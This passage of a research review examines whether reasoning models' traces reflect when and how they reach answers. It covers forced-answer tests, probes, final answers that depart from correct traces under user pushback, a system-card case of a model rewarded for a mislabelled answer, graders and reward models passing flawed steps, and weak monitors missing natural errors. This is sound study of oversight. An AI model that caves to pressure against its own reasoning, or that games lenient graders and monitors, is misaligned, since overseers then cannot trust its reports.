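On AIME, readers forced to answer early almost never gave the right answer until it had appeared in the text. With chains from Qwen3-4B, the accuracy curves of all four readers nearly coincided, although the readers differed widely in ability. On such problems, a forced-answer curve can therefore show when the answer appears in the chain more than when a model settles on it. The model that wrote the chain might give the right answer earlier than these weaker readers, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test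 that.

The results on the other tasks are less clear. On ZebraLogic, the answer is a whole grid, and the readers had already seen an average of 83 percent of its entries when they first gave the correct grid after being forced to answer. On MMLU-Pro, the readers already differed before seeing any of the chain, so many early answers came from their own knowledge.

A forced answer can also repeat a mistake in the chain. Dalton found 10 sums that two training stages of Olmo 3 could solve without reasoning, but for which the earlier stage had written a wrong chain. Given each chain up to its final answer, the earlier stage repeated the wrong result for all 10 sums, and the later stage for seven.

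Some jumps in preference do not come from copying. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, words that explicitly named the answer appeared 29 times before commitment and 1,751 times after it. Studies of forced answers could also count these words, or mark on each curve where the chain first states the answer.

A correct forced answer doesn't mean the model will keep it either. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) examined 24 partial chains from which the forced answer was always correct. The model continued each chain eight times. In one group of 12 chains, half of the continuations ended with a wrong answer, compared with about 2 percent in the other group. The study chose the chains using known outcomes, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

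A wrong forced answer is just as hard to interpret, since it may only be an intermediate result. Wang and Zhu attribute wrong answers to the demand for an answer, which a model would not normally meet in the middle of a calculation. The demand is less disruptive near the end of a chain, where an answer would come next anyway, so some answers could seem to settle later than they do.

### What each test can support

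Each tool answers a narrower question than "has the model decided?":

| Test | What a positive result supports | What a negative result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the final answer | The answer is predictable from the states. The probe may be using the next word or clues in the question. | This probe didn't find the answer at this position. The result means little unless the probe trained properly and can find a planted answer. |
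| Probe for correctness | Success is predictable, perhaps only from the difficulty of the problem. | Little about commitment, since a model can settle on an answer whether or not it is right. |
| Forced answering | The model can give the answer from the question and the text so far, possibly by copying it. | The model didn't give the answer on demand. It may have been able to earlier, or if left to continue. |
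| Repeated free continuation | The model usually reaches this answer from here, perhaps by doing the remaining work. | If the answers vary, the outcome is still open. |
| Steering or patching | Changing these states can change the answer. | The answer didn't depend on this particular change, provided that the method can change answers at all. |

Free continuation needs some randomness. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the model always picks the most probable token, continuing from any point in its own chain reproduces the rest of that chain. Ending with the same answer would then not be evidence that the model had already decided on it at that point.

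The negative result for repeated continuations is probably the most informative entry in the table. If continuations from the same point lead to different answers, the model can't have been firmly committed there, even if a probe or a forced answer suggests it was.

Showing that a model had committed at a given point would take several tests on the same chain:

1. **The answer is available early.** A probe predicts the final answer before the text states it, and does better than a classifier that sees only the question. At positions where the model is about to name a different candidate, the probe still finds the final answer.
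2. **The answer lasts.** Forced answers match it at that point and at every later one, and nearly all random continuations end with it.
3. **The remaining steps aren't needed to produce it.** The model gives the answer at once, with no room to finish the calculation. Otherwise, agreement between continuations may only mean that the model can reliably solve the problem.
4. **The early state affects the outcome.** Researchers replace the states up to that point with states from a run that reached a different answer, then let the model continue without further interference. The final answer changes to match.

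The fourth test is the hardest. The text before the chosen point must not reveal either answer, or the model could recover its original answer by reading that text. The researchers would also need to show that their method can change an answer when it should. Han and colleagues' steering failed this check.

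## When the final answer departs from the finished trace

Reasoning models write their thinking first, then a separate reply that often explains the answer before giving it. The reply can disagree with the thinking. On the apple problem, a model could finish thinking at 24 and then reply 27, or the reverse. Experiments have produced mismatches in both directions.

### A right trace and a wrong answer

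*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* examines what happens when a user keeps objecting to a correct answer. The user makes eight objections in random order without offering new evidence, including "Are you sure?", an appeal to what most people think, and the suggestion of a specific wrong answer. In one case, Qwen3-32B had correctly answered a question about where tonsil tissue is found. After "Are you sure?", its thinking again reached the correct option, C, but its reply gave D.

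To find such cases, the researchers used Qwen3-32B as a judge. It read only the trace, without the question or the correct answer, and named the option that the reasoning supported. The main measure starts from questions that the model first answered correctly. It takes the first round in which the answer turned wrong and asks how often the trace was still right. The results for Qwen3-32B were:

| Questions | Thinking mode | Answer turned wrong | Trace still right at that point |
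|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 12% | 34 of 67 (51%) |
| General knowledge | Off | 30% | 23 of 179 (13%) |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 18% | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37% | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| General knowledge, no options shown | On | 25% | 55% |
| GSM8K | On | 4% | 8 of 25 (32%) |

Mismatches make up a much larger share of failures with thinking on than with it off, and the paper concludes that reasoning creates them. The counts suggest that the share rose mainly because thinking prevented other failures, in which the reasoning failed too. On similar numbers of questions, thinking cut those failures from 156 to 33 in one comparison and from 70 to 20 in the other, while mismatches rose only from 23 to 34 and from 12 to 20.

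The figure of about one half also depends on the procedure. With a fixed order of objections and a different judge, the trace was still right in 69 percent of Qwen3-32B's failures. Across five Qwen3 sizes, the share ranged from 51 to 82 percent, with no steady trend by size. Results for other models rest on very few cases. In GPT-OSS 20B, the trace was still right in 12 of 14 failures on general knowledge and 9 of 17 on MMLU-Pro. In Gemma 4 31B, with its built-in thinking mode off, it was still right in 4 of 21 and 2 of 9.

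A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the first on 86 of 100 mismatches and found no clear conclusion in another 13. But both judges read traces cut to 6,000 characters, so they could have missed a change of answer late in a longer trace.

Mismatches seem to be much rarer when nobody is objecting. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answers from traces on factual questions and had another model infer the answer from what remained. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, the inferred answer differed from the model's own in 0.9 percent of English cases. The table implies higher rates under pressure, about 6 percent of the general-knowledge multiple-choice questions that the model first got right and about 9 percent of the MMLU-Pro ones. The rate without pressure was higher in other languages, reaching 8.5 percent in Korean, but Ovalle and colleagues translated those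 traces into English first, which may have added errors. Their automated judge agreed with human annotators on only 15 of 24 test cases.

### The moment before the answer

To locate the failure, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* adds a short opening for the answer just after the trace, so that the model is about to name an option, and measures the probability of each option. The correct option still ranked first in 67 of 80 mismatches (84 percent), and its probability averaged 0.82 across all 80. The paper concludes that the reasoning had reached the right answer and something later overrode it.

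The opposite cases, where the trace was wrong but the reply was right, support this. In 197 such cases, the correct option ranked first only 1.5 percent of the time. So at this position the model nearly always follows its trace, whether the trace is right or wrong, and departs from it later. One likely place is the explanation the model writes before naming its answer. Xiong and colleagues found that, for most of their models, letting the model explain first changed roughly 30 percent or more of the answers on GPQA, compared with making it answer at once.

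Chance may also contribute. If the software samples tokens, an option with a probability of 0.82 is passed over nearly one time in five, and a study that collects only wrong answers will include those cases. But chance can't easily explain why the problem was concentrated in rounds where the user had named a specific wrong option.

### Why restoring the trace's answer backfired

Changing the model's answer to match the trace lowered accuracy on general knowledge and MMLU-Pro and made almost no difference on GSM8K. The researchers made this change whenever the judge's reading of the trace differed from the model's answer. On general knowledge, it corrected 13 percent of these answers but turned 56 percent from right to wrong, which lowered overall accuracy by 2.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, it corrected 19 percent and turned 35 percent from right to wrong, which lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

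The paper's explanation is that a trace written under pressure mentions the user's option as well as the correct one, so a rewritten reply can pick up the wrong one. Most of the damage has a simpler explanation. The remedy can spoil an answer only if that answer was right. If a right answer disagrees with the trace, the trace must be wrong, so changing the answer to match the trace makes it wrong too. A deployed system doesn't know the correct answer, so it can't tell these cases from the ones where the trace is right.

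### A memorized answer that overrides the reasoning

In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model, Anthropic describes a wrong final answer that researchers traced to a likely internal cause. During training, the model repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48, which it gave as its final answer. The training data wrongly labelled 48 as correct, so the model had earned reward for that answer.

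The researchers traced the "48" to an internal feature that promotes that number and was already active while the model read the problem. An activation oracle applied to the problem statement also described 48 as the standard answer. So an answer tied to the question overrode the result of the reasoning. This is the kind of early answer that probes are used to detect, except that here the written working contradicted it.

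Anthropic calls the behaviour "answer thrashing" and did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the behaviour in about 0.01 percent of transcripts, a rate roughly 70 percent lower than in Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview eventually recovered in most cases.

### Wrong thinking and a right answer

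The reverse mismatch is easy to produce by planting a mistake. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started a model's thinking with a few lines that ended in a wrong calculation, then let the model continue. On the apple problem, the planted line might be "4 × 15 = 50". The model would continue to 38 and then 19, finish its thinking there, and still reply that each shop gets 24.

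The models were Qwen3-4B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, the distilled models corrected the mistake while thinking in less than 6 percent of cases, but they often gave the right answer in the reply. Qwen3-4B corrected it while thinking 43 percent of the time, which left fewer mistakes to correct in the reply.

Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. They ran several controls to check whether the models were remembering the answers or ignoring the trace. The share of GSM8K problems with wrong thinking and a right answer was:

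| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Distilled 8B | Distilled 14B | Distilled 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake planted, thinking continues | 20% | 55% | 77% | 74% |
| Thinking ends right after the mistake | 81% | 67% | 78% | 80% |
| Question hidden during the reply | 12% | 41% | 62% | 67% |
| Reply must open "Based on my thinking above" | 12% | 32% | 55% | 63% |
| Newly written problems | 49% | 69% | 71% | 72% |

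The new problems make memorization an unlikely explanation. The other controls are less conclusive. When the question is hidden, the trace still contains most of the quantities the model needs, and the model can use those to redo the sums. It does this in the printed examples, writing "3+4=7" in the reply where the thinking had 6. An opening phrase about the thinking doesn't prevent this either.

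A reader would therefore miss the correction only by reading the thinking and skipping the reply. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it made almost no difference whether the thinking stopped at the mistake or continued to a wrong conclusion, which suggests that the reply made little use of the conclusion. Requiring the model to give only a number right after the thinking would show whether it had the right answer before it redid the working.

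Models correct their own mistakes far less often than planted ones. When no error was planted, the trace was wrong and the final answer right on at most 1.9 percent of problems. This is partly because fewer traces contained errors, but even among GSM8K traces that went wrong naturally, only about 5 to 11 percent were followed by a correct answer. A model would not normally make the planted addition error, so redoing the sum corrects it, whereas an error the model made itself is more likely to recur.

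Phan and colleagues also took the average difference in internal states between replies that corrected a planted mistake and replies that followed correct thinking, and used it as a steering direction. Steering Qwen3-4B along this direction raised its accuracy on problems with planted mistakes from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and steering against it lowered accuracy to just over 50 percent. The direction clearly affects correction, but it also promotes words such as "Wait" and "Nope", so it may work by making the model more likely to write a correction. In that case, the result would not show that the model had corrected the mistake silently.

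### Mistakes planted during the thinking

A model usually recovers from a single bad step if it can continue reasoning afterward. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took chains that ended correctly, cut them at five points between 10 and 90 percent of their length, and altered the text there. The alterations included a wrong reasoning step, an invented mathematical fact, a passage from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated chain. Each model then continued its own chain eight times, and counted as robust on a problem if at least five continuations were right.

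Most models were close to perfect on all of these. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The two strongest, QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B, stayed above 99 percent accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row, with room to reason between them. The tests used only problems that all the models had already solved, so we can infer little from the results about mistakes on problems a model can barely solve.

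The models often began to recover by expressing doubt. Normally about 15 percent of sentences expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. Accuracy fell most consistently when another model paraphrased the chain so far, an alteration that was meant to be harmless. Paraphrasing removed much of the doubt, and the models continued in the more confident style.

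Adding "Wait" after the altered text helped mainly when the text was off topic. On logic problems, it raised robustness by 20.5 points after an unrelated opening placed early in the chain. It added only about 1 point after a wrong step or an invented fact at the same place, apparently because these models needed little help to notice the errors.

The same tendency to doubt can make a model reject a correct solution. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* took problems from the AIME 2024 competition and inserted "Alternatively," followed by the full solution after each "thought" in a model's chain. The models often kept reasoning for thousands of tokens and sometimes rejected the solution. One model accepted the right answer almost 3,000 tokens later, and seemingly only because it was running out of time.

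The result mentioned earlier, that models almost always went on to a wrong answer, comes from one hard problem and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On some other problems, the models accepted the solution fairly quickly. The study doesn't report an overall acceptance rate. It also didn't test inserted wrong solutions, so we can't tell whether the models failed to recognize a correct solution or rejected any text they hadn't written.

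### What decides between following and resisting

**Room to keep reasoning** has some of the best evidence, because Xiong and colleagues changed only whether the model could explain before answering. The table shows how often each model adopted a bare false conclusion, on GPQA and on 88 MMLU questions about global facts:

| Model | GPQA, at once | GPQA, after explaining | MMLU, at once | MMLU, after explaining |
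|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B | 77% | 23% | 98% | 86% |
| Distilled 14B | 47% | 24% | 58% | 59% |
| Distilled 32B | 40% | 17% | 71% | 74% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 24% | 15% | 37% | 42% |

When models had room to explain their answers, they followed the trace much less often on GPQA, but about as often on the factual questions. A model can redo a calculation in its reply, as the distilled models did after a planted mistake, but a factual question gives it much less to work through.

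**Model size** matters most when models answer at once. On GPQA, following then falls from 77 percent in the 7B model to 40 percent in the 32B model, but only from 23 to 17 percent when they explain first. Size is never the only difference between two models, though. von Recum and colleagues ran a cleaner test of overall ability by having one model continue another's altered chain. Recovery depended far more on which model continued the chain than on which had started it. QwQ-32B recovered 97 percent of the time from chains begun by the 1.5B model, while the 1.5B model recovered 67 percent of the time from chains begun by QwQ-32B and 65 percent from its own.

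This group has one controlled comparison of **training**, between the distilled 32B model and Skywork-OR1, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning. The rate of following false conclusions fell from 41 to 30 percent on GPQA and from 82 to 50 percent on MMLU, averaged over bare and well-argued conclusions, with and without room to explain. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025), which tested 15 open-weight models, also reports that reinforcement learning can improve recovery from misleading inserted reasoning after supervised training has stopped helping. But two models with the same starting point are weak evidence for a general rule, and a model that resists a false conclusion may also resist a true one.

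The position of altered text in a chain has opposite effects in different tests. Garcia found that a planted answer had the most influence at the end of a chain, while von Recum and colleagues found that early alterations did the most harm. The tests differ in whether the model must answer at once or can continue reasoning. A model that must answer at once tends to use the nearest statement of an answer. If it can continue, an early mistake can affect more of the remaining reasoning, while a late one comes after most of the correct working and possibly after the answer itself. Von Recum and colleagues varied the position systematically, but the amount of correct text before the alteration changed with it.

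**Contradiction with earlier steps** is the least tested of the five in reasoning models. Garcia, and Du and colleagues, paired right and wrong steps with right and wrong answers, but they did so in short, supplied solutions. To test it in long chains, researchers could insert the same mistake at the same position in two versions of a trace, one that had already established the correct value and one that hadn't. If models recovered much more often in the first version, the contradiction would be helping them recover.

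## What graders, monitors and people take from a finished trace

A trace has readers other than the model that wrote it, and the two timing questions matter to them differently. A grader has to decide whether a solution is sound, which doesn't depend on when its author settled on the conclusion. But a grader who relies on the answer line may accept bad steps. A monitor that tracks what a model is about to do can read every step correctly and still detect a settled answer late, as Boppana and colleagues' text-reading monitor did on easy questions.

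### Models that grade solutions

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) calls the grader's mistake "fallacy oversight", which it defines as ignoring errors in the steps and looking only at whether the final result is correct. Graders have many chances to make this mistake because models can reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) gives examples from olympiad problems. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes "miracle steps", in which a small Qwen3 model produced a crucial step or the answer without the reasoning needed to reach it.

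Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested whether seeing a chain changes a grader's verdict on the answer. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23 percent right. Ten models then judged each answer, once alone and once with the chain. Four of them show the range of results:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer alone | Wrong answers accepted: with chain | Right answers rejected: answer alone | Right answers rejected: with chain |
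|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

(The paper reports these errors as shares of all answers. The table converts them to shares of the wrong or right answers.)

After reading the chain, the weakest of these judges accepted more answers, while the strongest accepted fewer. With the chain, Claude judged more accurately overall but rejected nearly half of the right answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the chains, however, every judge accepted more answers after reading them, even the stronger ones.

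Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant sentences into the chains. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49 to 18 percent when the sentences came at the start, but only to 39 percent when they came at the end. This is compatible with the strong effect of Garcia's planted last lines, because the irrelevant sentences stated no answer and the judges received the answer separately.

The judges in this study had to give a verdict without reasoning first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that a thinking mode made a judge more robust to every bias tested, including a preference for longer responses. Graders that reason first may therefore be harder to sway than the table suggests.

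Graders also pass bad steps when there is no final answer to match, as in a proof, where the problem already states the conclusion. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, at a very high effort setting, wrongly accepted 112 proofs. The main fault was an unjustified logical leap in 51 of them and a calculation error in 15. The model also wrongly rejected 95 proofs, nearly all because it was too strict. *Hard2Verify* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then stated it in general, and Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step.

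None of these results directly shows whether a stated answer affects how graders judge the steps. Researchers could test this by giving graders the same faulty steps, once with a right final answer and once with a wrong one, and asking only about the steps.

### Reward models that score each step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Developers use the scores to choose between solutions or to train other models. Garcia warns that process reward models "may disproportionately reward answer expression over reasoning". Garcia infers this from the corruption results and did not test any reward models.

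As *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explains, a process reward model usually scores each step from the question and the text up to that point, so a closing answer line can't change the scores of earlier steps. The final answer can still matter through the training labels and through the score of the last step.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares step labels made by people with labels made by a common automatic method. In that method, a model continues from a step several times to see whether it reaches the right answer. The paper counted a step as correct if any of eight continuations reached it. Models often recover from mistakes, so a wrong step can be labelled correct. A reward model trained on 860,000 solutions labelled this way scored 40 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding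 the first wrong step. One trained on 264,000 solutions labelled by people scored 56.5.

To choose between solutions, the software usually multiplies each solution's step scores or takes the lowest, so one low score can lead it to reject a solution. In four openly available reward models, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40 percent of responses. That step usually contains the answer, and the researchers conclude that these models have shifted from judging the process to judging the outcome.

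This is the closest support for Garcia's warning, but it has another possible explanation. A mistake may become obvious only when the solution reaches an implausible answer. Removing the answer line and scoring the solutions again would help separate the two explanations, but the study didn't include that test.

The study also tested reward models on 521 solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step. Apart from the team's own two new models, none found the error in more than 38 percent of cases, averaged over four benchmarks. That sounds like fallacy oversight. But the same models also miss many errors in solutions with wrong answers, as a comparison with all the faulty solutions in ProcessBench shows:

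| Reward model | MATH: all faulty solutions | MATH: right answer, wrong step | Omni-MATH: all faulty solutions | Omni-MATH: right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 18% | 13% | 14% | 15% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 44% | 27% | 14% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 48% | 50% | 30% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (new) | 68% | 68% | 55% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (new) | 74% | 77% | 65% | 65% |

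For most of these models, a right answer made little difference to whether they found the error. Skywork's model on MATH is the clear exception. (The right-answer cases are included in the figures for all faulty solutions, which narrows any gap.)

General leniency seems to be the bigger problem. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model accepted 95 percent of correct steps but also 69 percent of wrong ones. They blame unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of human labels, 73 percent of steps are correct, although only 14 percent of whole solutions are. When they trained a model to rank a correct next step above a wrong one, the share of wrong steps it accepted fell to 47 percent.

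Their mathematics shows why this matters. Suppose a share $p$ of the sampled solutions is sound, and a reward model passes every sound solution and a share $\alpha$ of the unsound ones. As the number of samples grows, the probability that the chosen solution is sound approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

If half the solutions are sound and the model passes 40 percent of the rest, then at most 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 71 percent, of the solutions it passes are sound. More samples can't raise that limit.

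### Weaker models as readers

Developers may want a cheap, weak model to check a strong one or to learn from its traces. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how useful traces are to weak models. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. Two weak models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.2-1B, received increasingly long portions of the correct traces and could write up to 1,024 tokens of their own before answering. A trace's score is the weak models' average accuracy over all portions.

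GPT-OSS 120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, but its traces ranked eleventh for usefulness. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 were third and fourth in accuracy, and their traces ranked first and third, so the abstract overgeneralizes when it extends the GPT-OSS 120B result to the highest-performing models. Across all 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and usefulness was only −0.39. Longer traces tended to be more useful, but the ranking stayed broadly similar after adjusting for length.

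To check whether the weak models only got the answer once the trace stated it, Roytburg and colleagues dropped every portion that already contained it. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the originals, so the differences between traces don't come only from how early they state the answer. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that weaker readers can often reach the answer before the text states it, if they can continue the reasoning.

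The researchers then asked weak models to judge whether complete traces were correct. Some traces contained a planted wrong answer that carried through to the conclusion, while others had gone wrong naturally. On mathematics, the more useful a model's traces were for continuing, the fewer false alarms the weak monitors raised. The correlation between this usefulness and precision (the share of flagged traces that really were wrong) was about 0.9 for Phi-3-Mini. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length, perhaps because the monitors didn't know enough science to check the facts.

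These correlations are uncertain because they rest on about a dozen models. For anyone relying on a weak monitor, the difference between planted and natural errors matters at least as much. The monitors' F1 score, which combines precision with the share of errors caught, fell from 0.83 on planted errors to 0.47 on natural ones for GPT-OSS 120B, and from 0.93 to 0.80 for Kimi K2. The natural errors came from harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but a monitor tested only on planted errors could still look much better than it is.

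Reward models don't seem to measure this kind of usefulness. On problems that all 12 models had solved, reward scores had almost no correlation with how much a trace helped a weak reader. Training on these scores would do little to make a model write steps that others can follow.

### People

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) reports that people are poor at telling which sentences in a trace affected later ones. The researchers took DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B traces on GSM8K problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. They counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one if its meaning changed. Eighty participants then picked the influential sentence from four options, in 50 trials each. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

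The test may understate what readers can tell about the reasoning. In one example, the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the influential one is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model begins its next sentence differently, but nothing suggests that its calculation changes. The design also excluded the sentence immediately before the target, which is often the sensible choice. The result shows that readers can't predict how a trace would have continued, but not that they misjudge where the answer came from.

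Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge the answers themselves. The participants, 25 per condition, were high-school graduates facing hard Indian entrance-exam questions that few of them could solve. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
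|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the table, the trace raised acceptance only for right answers, which doesn't support the abstract's claim that traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The trace did, however, fail to help people catch wrong answers. Arguments on both sides may have helped, but a 7-point difference with about 100 judgments per condition could easily be due to chance.

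A trace that seemed to make sense was a poor reason to trust the answer. Participants accepted the answer 87 percent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36 percent of the time when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were right less often when they found it helpful (56 percent, compared with 67 percent).

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice errors in a chain of thought. Each of 800 participants read one chain leading to a moral judgment about an image and a short scenario. Participants reported an error in 69 percent of chains with a planted contradiction, 66 percent with an invented detail, 39 percent with a missing step and 16 percent with none of these flaws. Six models given the same task also had the most trouble with missing steps.

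Participants who missed an error agreed with the verdict more than those who caught it, with average ratings of 4.1 and 3.3 on a seven-point scale. This looks like a human version of fallacy oversight, but the researchers point out that it doesn't show that agreement makes people less attentive, since noticing an error could also make them disagree.

None of the three experiments put a wrong answer line under correct steps, so there is no human followed-wrong rate to compare with Garcia's. Missing steps may matter more in practice, because a model that has its answer early could leave out steps and still answer correctly, and readers find those gaps hardest to see.

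### One trace, read four ways

Suppose a model writes this faulty solution to the apple problem:

- 4 × 15 = 60 apples packed.
- 60 − 12 = 46 apples left.
- 46 ÷ 2 = 24 apples per shop.
- The answer is 24.

The text alone shows that the answer is right and the solution is wrong. The second line should give 48, not 46, and half of 46 is 23, not 24. A grader who checks only the last line would pass the solution. The text doesn't show how the model arrived at 24. It may have worked with 48 but written 46, or made two mistakes that cancelled out.

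Removing the answer line tests the reader, not the model that wrote the trace. If a grader passes the full solution but fails the shortened one, the answer line influenced its verdict. If it passes both, it may still rely on the 24 in the third line. Cutting that 24 too leaves "46 ÷ 2 =". A reader who continues from there should answer 23, while one who goes back to the question should answer 24.

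**Forced answers** give evidence about the original model. Suppose it gives 15 from the question alone, then 24 after each of the first three lines. It could produce the right answer before it wrote 46, and writing 46 didn't change that answer, so two mistakes that cancelled out are an unlikely explanation. But the model may have done the subtraction and division only when forced to answer. If it had given 23 after the second line, the 24 would more likely have come from a new mistake in the third line.

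A probe could show, without anyone asking for the answer, whether 24 was present in the model's internal states. The most useful reading comes just before the model writes 46, because a probe that only detects the next number would predict 46 there. If the probe predicts 24 instead, the internal states probably pointed to the right answer while the text was going wrong. A single confident reading could still be mistaken, as one was in DeepSeek-R1's Python trace, and even a correct reading wouldn't show that the model used those states to write 24.
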